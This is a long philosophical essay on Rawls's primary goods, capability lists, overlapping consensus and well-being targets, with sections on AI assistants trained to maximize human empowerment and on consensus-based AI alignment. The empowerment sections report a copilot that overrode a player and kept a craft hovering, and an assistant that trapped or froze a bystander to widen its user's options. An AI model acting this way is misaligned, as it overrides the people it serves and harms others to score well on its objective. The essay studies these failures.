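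Some richer goods also cost too much for one person to buy. Rawls argued in 1971 that justice doesn't permit a government to subsidize opera or universities simply because they are valuable in themselves, although citizens could agree to fund such things together. An orchestra would therefore depend on its admirers to organize and pay for it.

### The charge of individualism

In 1973, Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz argued that primary goods don't serve all plans of life equally well. Nagel thought these goods were more useful to people with individual plans than to people who think a good life requires a certain kind of society. Schwartz described a socialist who finds her good in work and community and believes that having a lot of wealth would harm her.

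Rawls replied to cases like the socialist's that nobody has to keep more than she wants. She can turn down the money or give it away, and she is free to join a commune. If she doesn't yet know her plan of life, it still makes sense for her to ask for more.

This works better for her own wealth than for everyone else's. Suppose a village has 60 households and its yearly festival needs help from at least 50 of them. A new road gives every household a higher income and more choice of jobs, and 15 of them move to the city. All 60 have gained by Rawls's measure. But the 45 that stay have lost the festival, and they can't get it back by refusing the extra income.

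Rawls later admitted that no society can make room for every way of life, and he argued that a society isn't unjust merely because some of them die out. That seems right as a defense of his view of justice, but it doesn't help a planner who uses primary goods to measure how well people are living, because her figures will show an improvement in the village whether or not there has been one.

### From resources to living

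Amartya Sen raised a different objection in a 1979 lecture, which was that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Suppose two people each earn $30,000, but one uses a wheelchair and has to spend $8,000 on the chair, taxis and an adapted home to get around as easily as the other does for free. Their incomes would count equally in an index of primary goods. If the wheelchair user earned $31,000, a planner concerned with the lowest incomes would help the other person first.

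Rawls's list is broader than income, but this doesn't fully answer Sen. Lundgard explains that capability theorists object more to using resources as the measure at all than to which resources are on the list. They would measure what people can actually do and be. Lundgard argues that the objection also applies to machine learning systems whose designers treat unfairness as a problem of reallocating resources.

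Rawls replied that he was working out principles for people whose abilities fall within a normal range, and that legislators could deal with illness and disability later, when they knew how common various conditions were and what treatment cost. He also wanted a measure that citizens could check. They can fairly easily find out what someone earns and which rights she has, but it is much harder to find out what she is able to do with them.

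These are good reasons to keep the measure simple in a constitution. But the first is a weak reason for a planner to target that measure, since the people she would set aside until later include many of those who most need her help.

### Psychological well-being as a primary good

Sam Wren-Lewis proposed a different extension of the list in 2013. Hersch reports that Wren-Lewis counts psychological well-being, including mood and satisfaction with life, among the things a state must provide so that people can pursue whatever they think good. The proposal is appealing because someone with severe depression may have every liberty and a decent income and still be unable to do much with them.

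Hersch objects that this can't justify policies to promote well-being in general, because psychological well-being may be only one aspect of it. He adds that this is no criticism if Wren-Lewis never intended to give an account of overall well-being. In a later article, Wren-Lewis argued that psychological well-being tends to be a good sign of well-being, that people tend to care about it, and that it helps them think and stay motivated, though each of these claims can be false in some settings. Hersch replies, as he did to Hausman, that officials still have no way to choose between conflicting measures.

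The main attraction of Wren-Lewis's proposal as a shared target is that it can count mental states without requiring anyone to accept hedonism. But it counts them only as far as they help people pursue their aims. Suppose a drug made people calm and content but less able to carry out their plans. A hedonist might want everyone to take it. On Wren-Lewis's proposal, the government would have a reason to refuse to provide it, because the drug defeats the purpose of providing psychological well-being. The same reasoning gives little support to promoting intense enjoyment, since most people can pursue their aims without it.

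### The index problem

Deciding who is worst off by using several primary goods requires combining them into an index. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, describes how Rawls tried to simplify this. Basic liberties and fair opportunities are the same for everyone, so only income, wealth and the powers of office need weights. The better-off usually have more of all of these, so the weights matter only for the least advantaged group. To set the weights, Rawls suggested asking which combination of goods a representative member of that group would rationally prefer.

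Kenneth Arrow thought that weighing several primary goods against each other was, in principle, as hard as comparing people's levels of well-being, the comparison that primary goods were supposed to make unnecessary. Richard Arneson described the difficulty as a dilemma. If an index of primary goods has the same weights for everyone, people with unusual preferences can complain that the state is judging their lives by someone else's idea of the good. If the weights follow each person's own preferences, the index seems to become a measure of welfare.

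Sen hoped his intersection approach would help, because the index would then rank people only where all reasonable weightings agree. The easiest case is when one person has more of everything than another, because then the weights don't seem to matter.

A two-person example shows that even this can go wrong. A bundle (*a*, *b*) gives a person income *a* and authority at work *b*. Mara, who cares more about income, values it at 3*a* + *b*, while Jon, who cares more about authority, values it at *a* + 3*b*.

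| | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Mara, 3*a* + *b* | (4, 4), worth 16 to her | (5, 1), worth 16 to her |
| Jon, *a* + 3*b* | (3, 3), worth 12 to him | (6, 2), worth 12 to him |

Neither of them minds which situation they are in. In the first, Mara has more of both goods than Jon, so the index ranks her as better off. In the second, Jon has more of both, so the index ranks him as better off. But if we respect their own preferences, neither person's position has improved or worsened. Mara can't be better off than Jon in one situation and worse off in the other when nothing has changed for either of them. (The 16 and the 12 don't settle who is better off, because they are on different scales.)

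Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, prove that the intersection approach conflicts with the Pareto principle unless people have identical preferences. The Pareto principle here means respecting each person's own ranking of her situations. Fleurbaey explains that the conflict arises because someone can have plenty of everything in a mix that suits her badly, while someone with less has nearly the ideal mix for him.

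This problem arises when a planner wants to give priority to the worst-off, because she can't identify them just from agreement that more income and more authority are each good for a person. It doesn't arise if she only compares options theory by theory, as under the Pareto rule.

Fleurbaey avoids the contradiction by comparing everyone with a reference bundle. Suppose the bundle contains equal amounts of the two goods. In both situations, Mara would be just as content with 4 units of each good, and Jon with 3, so Mara is better off in both. The index still follows each person's own preferences.

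The choice of reference bundle can change the answer, however. If it has 3 units of income for each unit of authority, Mara's holdings are worth 1.6 such bundles to her and Jon's are worth 2 to him, so Jon is better off throughout. The ranking switches when the reference bundle has 1.8 units of income per unit of authority. Mara's and Jon's preferences don't determine which bundle to use. Fleurbaey would choose it on grounds of fairness, for example by starting from an equal share of the available resources. Rawls might not have minded this, since he called constructing the index "a moral and practical problem".

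Fleurbaey proves that the same kind of conflict arises when we compare the options people have instead of the goods they hold. He reports that even some economists of the Chicago school thought two people equally well off if they can choose from the same set, whatever they prefer. A badly composed set may be less of a problem than a badly composed bundle, because its owner still has some choice, but she would be better off with options that suited her.

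### AI assistants that enlarge people's options

AI researchers have built assistants on an idea much like Rawls's first justification. It is hard to infer what a person wants, and an assistant that guesses wrong can do harm. So the researchers train the assistant to increase the person's ability to affect her surroundings, hoping this will help her whatever her goal is. They call this ability empowerment.

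Their usual measure, which goes back to 2005, is the most information that a person's sequence of actions *A* can carry about the state *S* she ends up in:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*),

where the maximum is over the ways she might choose her actions, and *I* is the mutual information between the two. If chance plays no part, this is the logarithm of the number of distinct states she can reach. Someone who can reach 8 states has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and doubling her options adds one bit.

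In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested this in a simulated grid. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. Some versions of the assistant tried to infer the goal from the person's movements, while another maximized the person's empowerment. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials and, in brackets, the average number of steps in the successful ones.

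| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Treats every space as a possible goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

The assistants that inferred goals sometimes put a block on top of the person's real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new information, and both stayed stuck. The empowerment assistant avoided this trap, but people took longer to reach their goals, nearly twice as long in the center as with an assistant that had the right candidate goal. The means-based target therefore protected people well against a wrong guess but slowed them down when a correct guess was available.

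Du and colleagues also ran a study with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site adjusted the player's controls. In one version, its reward included a bonus based on a rough proxy for empowerment, the variety of positions the craft could reach from its current state. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this version and 17% without the bonus. They also found that the copilot made parts of the task easier.

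When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing any landing. They attribute this to an excessive priority on stability. The failure also fits what the bonus measures. A craft can still go to many places while it is in the air but not once it is on the ground, so landing gives up options, even though the player wanted those options in order to land.

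A planner who maximized primary goods could make the same mistake. Money and free time are useful because people eventually use them. If the planner's score depends on how much money and free time people have left, she has a reason to discourage them from committing to anything, including marriage or lengthy training. Rawls's scheme avoids this because citizens decide when to use their share.

### Whose goals the options serve

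Myers, Ellis and colleagues adapted the method to more complex settings in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). They measure "effective" empowerment, which is how much a person's actions influence the future given how she actually behaves, rather than how she might behave at best. They report that their version outperformed earlier methods in harder versions of the grid and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

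They also ask when more empowerment leads to more of what people want, and prove that it guarantees a certain level of reward on average if the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that the person tends to act in ways that serve her goals, that every state can eventually be reached, and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all the states.

The last assumption is a strict version of "whatever else she wants", and real goals don't fit it, since far more people want close friends than want to count grass. An assistant that values every reachable state equally could give up an option that nearly everybody cares about to gain several that hardly anyone cares about. Measuring empowerment by people's actual behavior may reduce this problem, since options they never use should count for less, but the guarantee still depends on goals being evenly spread.

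*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. Programmers often complain that such assistants begin well and then write the wrong thing. Ellis and colleagues used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of existing human-written code was. They trained the assistant to complete only the predictable part and to stop where the programmer's next move became hard to guess, leaving the real decisions to her.

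In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also made 38% fewer suggestions. In tests with another language model simulating the programmer, it raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation.

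The study was small, and a coding assistant has far less power than a planner. But the assistant succeeded partly because it did only the routine work that almost any version of the program would need and left the rest to the programmer. Rawls meant primary goods to work more like this than like a copilot that keeps the craft in the air.

### Helping one person at another's expense

These experiments mostly involved one person and one assistant. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a bystander. In their grids, the user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching a goal, and one person's success didn't prevent the other's. The assistant aimed to increase only the user's options, using four measures of them.

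In one grid, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a corridor, which trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, or pulled the box back afterward, but its objective gave it no reason to. In another grid, it could freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it learned to do so more and more often. The bystander lost options in all four example grids and under all four measures.

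Yang and colleagues then generated 110 variations of the corridor grid by moving the goal and a key that people had to collect first. The empowerment assistant reduced the bystander's options in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the corridor, where the assistant couldn't block the way. This result overstates how common the problem is, because every variation kept the same walls and narrow corridor, and Yang and colleagues say this kind of harm requires such a bottleneck. Still, it shows that an assistant can harm someone even when people's goals don't conflict.

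The obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's options in 52% of the 106 problem cases and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned less. Yang and colleagues consider the user's loss a drawback because the assistant is there to help the user. A public planner has no favored user and might think the exchange fair, but she would then need a rule for dividing options between people.

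Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose such a rule. Drawing on Sen's capability approach, they measure a person's power by the goals she could attain. If *C* is her chance of attaining a particular goal, with a discount for delay, her power is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^*ζ*,

where the sum is over all the goals she might have. They suggest *ζ* = 2, which favors reliable options over doubtful ones. Ignoring delay, eight goals that she can attain for certain give her 3 bits. Sixteen goals that she has an even chance of attaining give her only 2, because each adds a quarter to the sum.

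They then combine people's power in a way that favors equality:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξ I*),

where the sum is now over people. A larger *ξ* gives more priority to those with the least power and brings the rule closer to maximin. Suppose *ξ* = 1. If two people have 3 bits each, *P* is 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the total is the same but *P* falls to about 0.9. An assistant following this rule would have a reason not to trap the bystander to give the user a little more freedom.

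Heitzig and Potham give proofs and work through simple cases, but they leave experiments to a companion paper. They also recommend maximizing the measure only "softly", so that the AI system favors better actions without always taking the best one.

Their measure of power counts all the goals on its list equally because they want the system to avoid judging which goals are worth having. But suppose a person can attain eight goals for certain, one of which is to grow old near her closest friends. If a planner replaced that goal with two different ways of decorating a kitchen, she would have nine, and her measured power would rise from 3 bits to about 3.17. To count this as a loss, the planner would have to hold that some options matter more than others, as Rawls did. He gave priority to particular liberties and not to liberty as such, so a planner who followed him couldn't make up for the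 loss of one basic liberty by adding any number of minor ones.

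## Overlapping consensus and lists of capabilities

Rawls gave some liberties priority over others, and citizens with different religions and philosophies might rank them differently. He thought they could still accept one conception of justice, each for their own reasons, and he called this an overlapping consensus. He developed the conception first and then asked whether their views could support it. If he had instead built it from what existing views share, it would face the same charge as a core-only target.

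### A conception first, agreement afterward

Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, rejects one way of drawing up a list of primary goods, which is to survey the doctrines people hold and choose a list near their "center of gravity", roughly an average of what their followers would ask for. He calls this "political in the wrong way" because it tailors justice to whichever doctrines happen to exist, even though it looks like the surest route to agreement.

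Rawls starts from the idea of society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) argues that people in a democracy already know such ideas, at least intuitively, from their institutions and traditions. Rawls develops these ideas into principles of justice and a list of primary goods, leaving religious and philosophical doctrines aside. He asks only afterward whether people could support the result from within their own doctrines.

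In Rawls's model case of an overlapping consensus, a religious believer supports the basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration. A follower of Kant or Mill derives them from a liberal moral philosophy. A third person has only a loose collection of values and thinks the political ones normally outweigh the rest when they conflict.

The order affects what the list can contain. A theorist who takes the intersection of existing doctrines has to drop anything that even one of them omits. Under Rawls's procedure, free choice of occupation can stay on the list even if some religion has no teaching about it, as long as its believers can accept it.

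Rawls's consensus doesn't need everyone's support. He considers it unreasonable to use the state's power to impose a doctrine on others, and his example is someone who rejects constitutional government because they believe there is no salvation outside the Church. He objects to enforcing this teaching without claiming that it is false. By this standard, an ascetic who leaves other people's comforts alone could be reasonable, while a hedonist who wanted to drug everyone by force would not be. Taylor instead admitted theories of well-being that were popular and well tested.

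### From a truce to a consensus

Critics might call this utopian, so Rawls describes how an overlapping consensus could develop from a modus vivendi, a truce between groups with conflicting aims. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They accepted toleration because the alternative was endless war, and either side would have abandoned it if it had become dominant.

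In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls put a constitutional consensus between the truce and the overlapping consensus. At this stage, people sincerely accept democratic procedures and certain political rights, such as voting and free political speech, but they don't share a deeper idea of society that would justify these procedures and rights. An overlapping consensus is deeper because people also share the ideas of fair cooperation and free and equal citizenship behind the principles. It is also broader because it covers society's main institutions as a whole and includes freedom of conscience, fair opportunity and the meeting of basic needs.

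Rawls thinks this can happen because most people's religious and moral views are fairly loose. People can come to value a constitution for what it achieves before they ask how it fits with their other beliefs. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise those beliefs instead of rejecting the constitution. Their trust grows as they see others doing their part.

Political argument then deepens the consensus, since a group that wants outsiders' support has to offer reasons they can accept. Practical problems broaden it, because the right to vote is worth little to people who can't speak freely or are too poor and uneducated to take part in politics.

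On this account, agreement gains content as it becomes more secure, which is the opposite of a drift toward the lowest common denominator. But Rawls shows only that this is possible. He conceded in 1987 that an overlapping consensus often plainly cannot be reached until people change some firmly held beliefs.

### Theories without citizens

The stages depend on people who live under institutions, come to value them and revise their beliefs. A planner who compares hedonism with desire theory has only the theories to work with. After years under a policy that encouraged friendship, a hedonist might come to value it for its own sake, but she would then no longer be a hedonist, and hedonism itself would not have changed.

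This is less of an obstacle if the planner seeks agreement among people rather than among theories. Few people hold a theory of well-being as strictly as philosophers state it, so the public could come to agree on some richer goods even though the theories never converge.

She would also need a starting point. Rawls could begin with fair cooperation because he was asking what citizens owe one another. It's harder to find an equally familiar idea of what makes a life go well that doesn't already favor one of the theories.

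Rawls's conception also differs in scope. It applies to the constitution and questions of basic justice, and he leaves friendship, family life and voluntary associations largely to other values. He could therefore omit deep friendship without implying that it mattered less than income.

His test for telling a consensus from a truce does transfer well. He asks whether each group would keep supporting the shared conception if that group became dominant. By that test, a hedonist's support for friendship resembles the sixteenth-century truce, though it depends on what other sources of pleasure are available rather than on the balance of power.

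### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, provides the strongest case that a list meant for consensus can be rich. She argues that a decent society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in ten central capabilities:

1. **Life**: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. **Bodily health**: being healthy, well nourished and adequately housed.
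3. **Bodily integrity**: moving about freely, being safe from assault, and having choice in sex and reproduction.
4. **Senses, imagination and thought**: using them with the help of a good education, including in art, science and religion.
5. **Emotions**: loving, grieving and forming attachments to people and things.
6. **Practical reason**: forming a view of the good and thinking critically about how to live.
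7. **Affiliation**: living with and caring about others, and having the social bases of self-respect.
8. **Other species**: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. **Play**: laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
10. **Control over one's environment**: taking part in politics, holding property and finding work on equal terms with others.

Only the first two items and parts of the third and tenth resemble the necessities that critics of robust targets expect to find. The list covers knowledge under thought, friendship under emotions and affiliation, and enjoyment under play. It covers achievement less fully, since it includes the chance to make things and plan one's life but not success in doing so.

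Nussbaum has several reasons to expect that people with different outlooks could accept her list of capabilities. She wants people to have each opportunity, whether or not they use it, so someone who can play may still choose to work all the time, and a celibate monk can support other people's sexual freedom. She words the items generally so that each country can work out the details itself. She also follows Rawls in presenting the list as a free-standing moral view, based on the idea of human dignity, which people can accept without sharing a religion or a metaphysics.

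The thresholds also restrict trade-offs. A government that leaves people without a minimum of affiliation can't make up for it by giving them extra health care.

### Does the agreement exist?

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum wrote that her list already represented a kind of overlapping consensus, because she had revised it over years of cross-cultural discussion. After meeting women in India, for example, she put more emphasis on bodily integrity and property.

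The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 2003 that the list owed more to the life of a highly educated Western woman than to the poor women Nussbaum had talked to. The philosopher Alison Jaggar objected that Nussbaum alone decided which criticisms would change the list.

Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit tested Nussbaum's list for their book *Disadvantage* (2007) by interviewing disadvantaged people, and people who worked with them, in Britain and Israel. The interviewees broadly recognized her categories and suggested additions, such as being able to do good to others. When they picked out the most important categories, six stood out: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation, control over one's environment, and senses, imagination and thought.

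This result partly supports the lowest-common-denominator charge. Play and practical reason weren't in the top group, but affiliation and imagination were, even among people who had good reason to put material needs first. The study covered only two fairly rich countries, so it can't establish worldwide agreement.

Practical reason is probably the hardest item to defend as common ground. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The parents feared that high school would draw the children away from the community's way of life. Nussbaum can reply that nobody has to use a capability. That reply works well for play, but these parents objected to the opportunity itself.

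She later made the more modest claim that a consensus doesn't have to exist yet if people could plausibly reach one over time. This brings her closer to Rawls and means that a survey showing disagreement today wouldn't refute the list. But a planner who needs a target this year can't treat a consensus that might form in fifty years as existing agreement, and would have to defend play or practical reason on its merits.

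### Agreeing without asking why

The debate over human rights raises the same question about how much people can agree on. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain took part in the discussions that led to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. He reported that the participants agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why". He wanted them to share beliefs that could guide action, even if they explained those beliefs differently.

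The Declaration was far from minimal, covering education, work, political participation, rest, leisure and even the enjoyment of the arts. Forty-eight countries voted for it, eight abstained and none voted against. The vote is weak evidence of a moral consensus, because governments often sign things that they or their citizens don't believe. But it shows that negotiators with different outlooks can produce a long list.

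Michael Ignatieff, a historian and later a politician, has argued for a much shorter list. He thinks human rights can be compatible with many ways of living only if they set out the minimal conditions for "any life at all". His priority is to stop killing, torture, rape and assault. Critics of robust welfare targets fear that agreement leads to such a list, but Ignatieff recommends one, calling it "the most we can hope for".

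Joshua Cohen, in *Minimalism About Human Rights* (2004), replies that this argument confuses two kinds of minimalism. Justificatory minimalism means not appealing to one religion or philosophy when we publicly defend human rights, because we want people who hold other views to accept those rights too. Substantive minimalism limits the rights themselves, mainly to protection from violence. Cohen accepts justificatory minimalism but denies that it leads to substantive minimalism.

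He uses the idea of membership in a political society to explain how a list can be long without resting on a contested philosophy. A government treats people as members if it gives their interests due consideration, both in how it makes decisions and in what it decides. People who accept this idea can argue about what membership requires, but it plausibly requires education and a chance to take part in public life as well as physical safety. They can also accept the idea for different reasons, as in Rawls's model case.

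Cohen's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that tolerance alone requires lowering a target to survival, but it doesn't show how far above survival the target can be set. A political society can exclude someone by denying her schooling, but not by failing to give her a close friend or an ecstatic experience.

Cohen argues in *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?* that justice requires democracy but that there is no human right to it, because human rights are only some of the rights that justice supports. A country could respect every human right and still be unjust. By the same reasoning, a planner could secure every good on a consensus list and still leave people with lives much worse than they could have had.

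Other arguments for a short list have nothing to do with tolerance. Cohen mentions the worry that a long list would stretch the resources for monitoring and enforcement. Simpson (2021), in *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights*, adds that we might want a theory of human rights to give determinate answers, which can also support minimalism. It's easier to tell whether the police have beaten a prisoner than whether a town offers enough opportunity for play.

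### Consensus as a basis for AI alignment

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applied these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that designers shouldn't try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if they found it, they probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so they would be imposing their values on people who reasonably disagreed. He proposes looking for fair principles that people could endorse despite their differences, and considers an overlapping consensus on human rights as one source of them.

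Gabriel runs into a trade-off between agreement and guidance. Rights against harm have wide support, but they mostly rule actions out rather than give an AI system goals to pursue. Rights to goods such as health care and education provide goals, but fewer people around the world accept them. A designer who insisted on the widest possible agreement would end up with a set of prohibitions. This needn't do the damage of a core-only target, since a system can obey a ban on violence without sacrificing everything else to maximize safety. But Gabriel also points out that an AI system can be safe and still fall far short of what people want.

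Another approach is to compare existing codes of AI ethics. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 documents that found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. The review also found that the documents differed over what the principles meant and how to apply them. For example, one reader might think fairness requires only unbiased procedures, while another thinks it also concerns who gains and loses from the technology.

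Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia had little representation. Gabriel concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature. A genuine one would have to include people from many cultures and give concrete guidance, and people would have to keep endorsing it after seeing it in practice.

### Reconciling what people value

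In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to get past vague principles by interviewing people about their values. They oppose averaging values or choosing those with the broadest support. They argue that averaging hides how different values suit different situations, ignores what people learn as they get older and face new circumstances, and would mean settling for "the fat middle of wisdom".

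They give an example from Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which the AI company Anthropic asked members of the public to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. One of the resulting principles was to choose the response with "the most good qualities". As advocates of a rival method, they had a reason to pick a weak example, but it does show that a search for agreement can make a principle so general that it gives a chatbot little guidance, which is a different problem from reducing it to survival and health.

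Their own method, Moral Graph Elicitation, has four main steps:

1. Each participant picks a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. The three options concerned abortion, a child who won't do his homework, and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.
2. A chatbot built on the language model GPT-4 asks what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If the participant offers a slogan, it asks about choices she has made and what she paid attention to. It then writes a "values card" listing the things that matter to her in themselves, and she can correct it.
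3. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what was important in the old one or balanced it with something else that mattered.
4. When a majority says yes, the researchers add an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The network of arrows is the moral graph. They rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, which gives more credit to a value if it beats others that have themselves done well.

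The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. It took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, and the judgments formed only one small cycle. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value's final position was fair when they were shown it.

The resulting values were substantive. On the parenting question, participants judged that someone who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, because curiosity better served the same aim of achievement and growth. They didn't rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment, so the graph kept both. A planner who took only what everyone had mentioned at the start would probably have left out all three values.

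The method also gave weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts. In about 60 of the conversations on abortion, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ordering as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count.

This is closer to Rawls's account than to an intersection, because people can endorse a value they didn't start with. But participants did so within minutes, after reading stories that GPT-4 had written to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could have influenced the answers. They also studied only Americans, and hadn't yet tested whether people would like a chatbot trained on the graph. People's views on what a chatbot should consider are only indirect evidence of what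 they think makes a life go well.

One published interview shows how apparent agreement can hide disagreement. A Christian participant began by calling abortion murder and ended with a card titled "Religious Adherence", under which the chatbot would help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion. The interviewer told her that the card would guide only the chatbot's conversations with her, and she accepted it "but only with fellow Christians". The researchers then placed her value in the shared graph, which they had designed to guide a chatbot's conversations with everyone.

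## Testing a target for lost goods

People can endorse the same list or values card and mean different things by it, so a planner can't judge a target by how many people accept its wording. She has to compare the lives people would lead under it. A simple test has four steps:

1. List the goods that each theory of well-being values, as ends or as means.
2. Sort them into goods the target counts, goods it keeps only as means to something it counts, and goods it ignores.
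3. Describe two futures that are equal in everything the target counts but unequal in one of the other goods.
4. Ask each theorist whether one future is worse. If she says yes, ask how much of the core she would give up to have the other.

The last question measures how strongly each theorist objects without requiring a common unit for all the theories. Suppose that, in the twelve-unit example, two futures each have 9 units in the core. The first also has 1 unit each of achievement, knowledge and intense enjoyment, and the second has none. The theorist who values achievement scores the first future at 4 and the second at 3. She would score them equally if the first future's core fell from 9 units to 4, since √4 + 1 = 3, so her objection to the second is worth 5 units of the core. The theorists who value knowledge and enjoyment object just as strongly. The austere theorist and a core-only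 planner see no difference between the futures because they value only the core.

This measure exaggerates the objections of someone who cares little about the core, because she will give up a lot of it for almost anything. The answers are therefore more useful for ranking one theorist's objections than for comparing objections between theorists.

The third step can also feel artificial. If friends keep people healthy, a future without them would normally contain more illness, so the planner has to imagine that better medicine makes up the difference. But a strong optimizer would look for such medicine, as in the earlier case of the drug for loneliness.

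### Seven goods

The table shows the first two steps applied to two targets. The narrow target includes only survival, health and resources. The broad target, the shared core drawn from Taylor's markers, also includes happiness, supportive relationships, personal development and rewarding employment.

| Good | Narrow target | Broad target | Who objects most to losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Ignores it unless it raises health or income | Keeps the effort but not the success | Desire theorists, if people want it; many list theorists |
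| Knowledge | Keeps what is useful | Counts it as far as it develops people in ways every theory welcomes | List theorists; neo-Aristotelians |
| Deep friendship | Keeps what prolongs life | Counts it as far as it supports people | List theorists; some neo-Aristotelians |
| Intense enjoyment | Ignores it | Depends on how the planner measures happiness | Hedonists |
| Beauty | Ignores it | Keeps the appreciation of art as part of personal development | Some list theorists |
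| Religious life | Keeps any benefit to health | Keeps the company and comfort it brings | Believers |
| Rare ways of living | Ignores them | Ignores them | Desire and life-satisfaction theorists, on behalf of the people who want them |

A test for achievement compares two groups of mathematicians who work equally hard and enjoy it equally. One group proves new theorems. The other works on problems that officials have already solved but whose answers they keep secret. A hedonist has no reason to prefer either future. A desire theorist will object to the second if the mathematicians wanted to discover something new, and many list theorists will object to it whatever they wanted.

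The theorists disagree about knowledge in a similar way. Suppose people in two futures are equally skilled and content, but in one of them nobody knows how stars form. A list theorist may think this ignorance is a serious loss, while a desire theorist will see a loss only for people who want to know.

The test for friendship compares a future in which people have known each other for thirty years with one in which they have a weekly lunch club and excellent doctors. Theorists of several kinds could object to the second future. A hedonist would also object if old friends gave people more pleasure, but the planner could then try to satisfy her by making the lunches more enjoyable.

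A target that measures happiness can still miss intense enjoyment. Suppose one woman's happiness is 6 units every day of the year, for a total of 2,190. Another's is 6 on 355 days and 60 on the other ten, for a total of 2,730. If a survey asks how happy they usually feel, both will answer 6. A hedonist who adds up pleasure thinks the second woman's year was about 25% better, so even a hedonist can object to the survey, though it was meant to measure the one thing hedonists care about.

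The test can't detect every loss that people care about. If a planner floods a beautiful valley that nobody has ever seen or wanted to see, no theorist of well-being has to say that anyone is worse off. Someone who objects must think that beauty matters apart from its effect on people's lives. Some religious objections may be similar. A nun might say that she prays because God deserves it, whether or not it is good for her. A planner who asks only about well-being will understate any objection she raises on those grounds, or miss it altogether.

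### Losses to everyone and losses to a few

If nobody has a close friend, almost any description of a typical life will show the loss, but most people's lives stay much the same when a region's only monastery closes. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, 40 of them monks, and a planner turns the monastery into a clinic. Each monk's life gets worse by 5 points on some agreed scale, and everyone else's improves by 0.1 points. The town's average rises by about 0.08 points. A planner who applied the test only to the average resident would find nothing wrong.

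She should therefore repeat the third step for the people who have the most to lose. This matters especially for desire theory and life-satisfaction theory, because under these theories the same change can be good for one person and bad for her neighbor. It matters less for hedonism if the monks would soon be just as cheerful elsewhere, but a hedonist would need some evidence of that.

Some minority goods need a minimum number of participants. A language dies when too few people speak it, and the village festival in the earlier example ended when 15 of the 60 households moved away. A small gain for the people who leave can end the good for everyone who stays. The planner can't discover this by asking each person separately whether she would take a better-paid job in the city, because each may reasonably say yes while hoping that the others stay.

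### The Human Development Index and the UK measures

The Human Development Index, which the UN Development Programme has published since 1990, comes close to the narrow target. The economist Mahbub ul Haq wanted a single number simple enough to compete with national income for politicians' attention. He persuaded Amartya Sen to help design it, though Sen had doubts about reducing development to one figure. The index's simplicity also made it possible to compare countries with very different statistical offices.

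The index combines life expectancy, years of schooling and income per head. Its compilers convert each into a score between 0 and 1 and take the geometric mean, the cube root of their product. They use the logarithm of income, so an extra $1,000 raises the income score more in a poor country than in a rich one.

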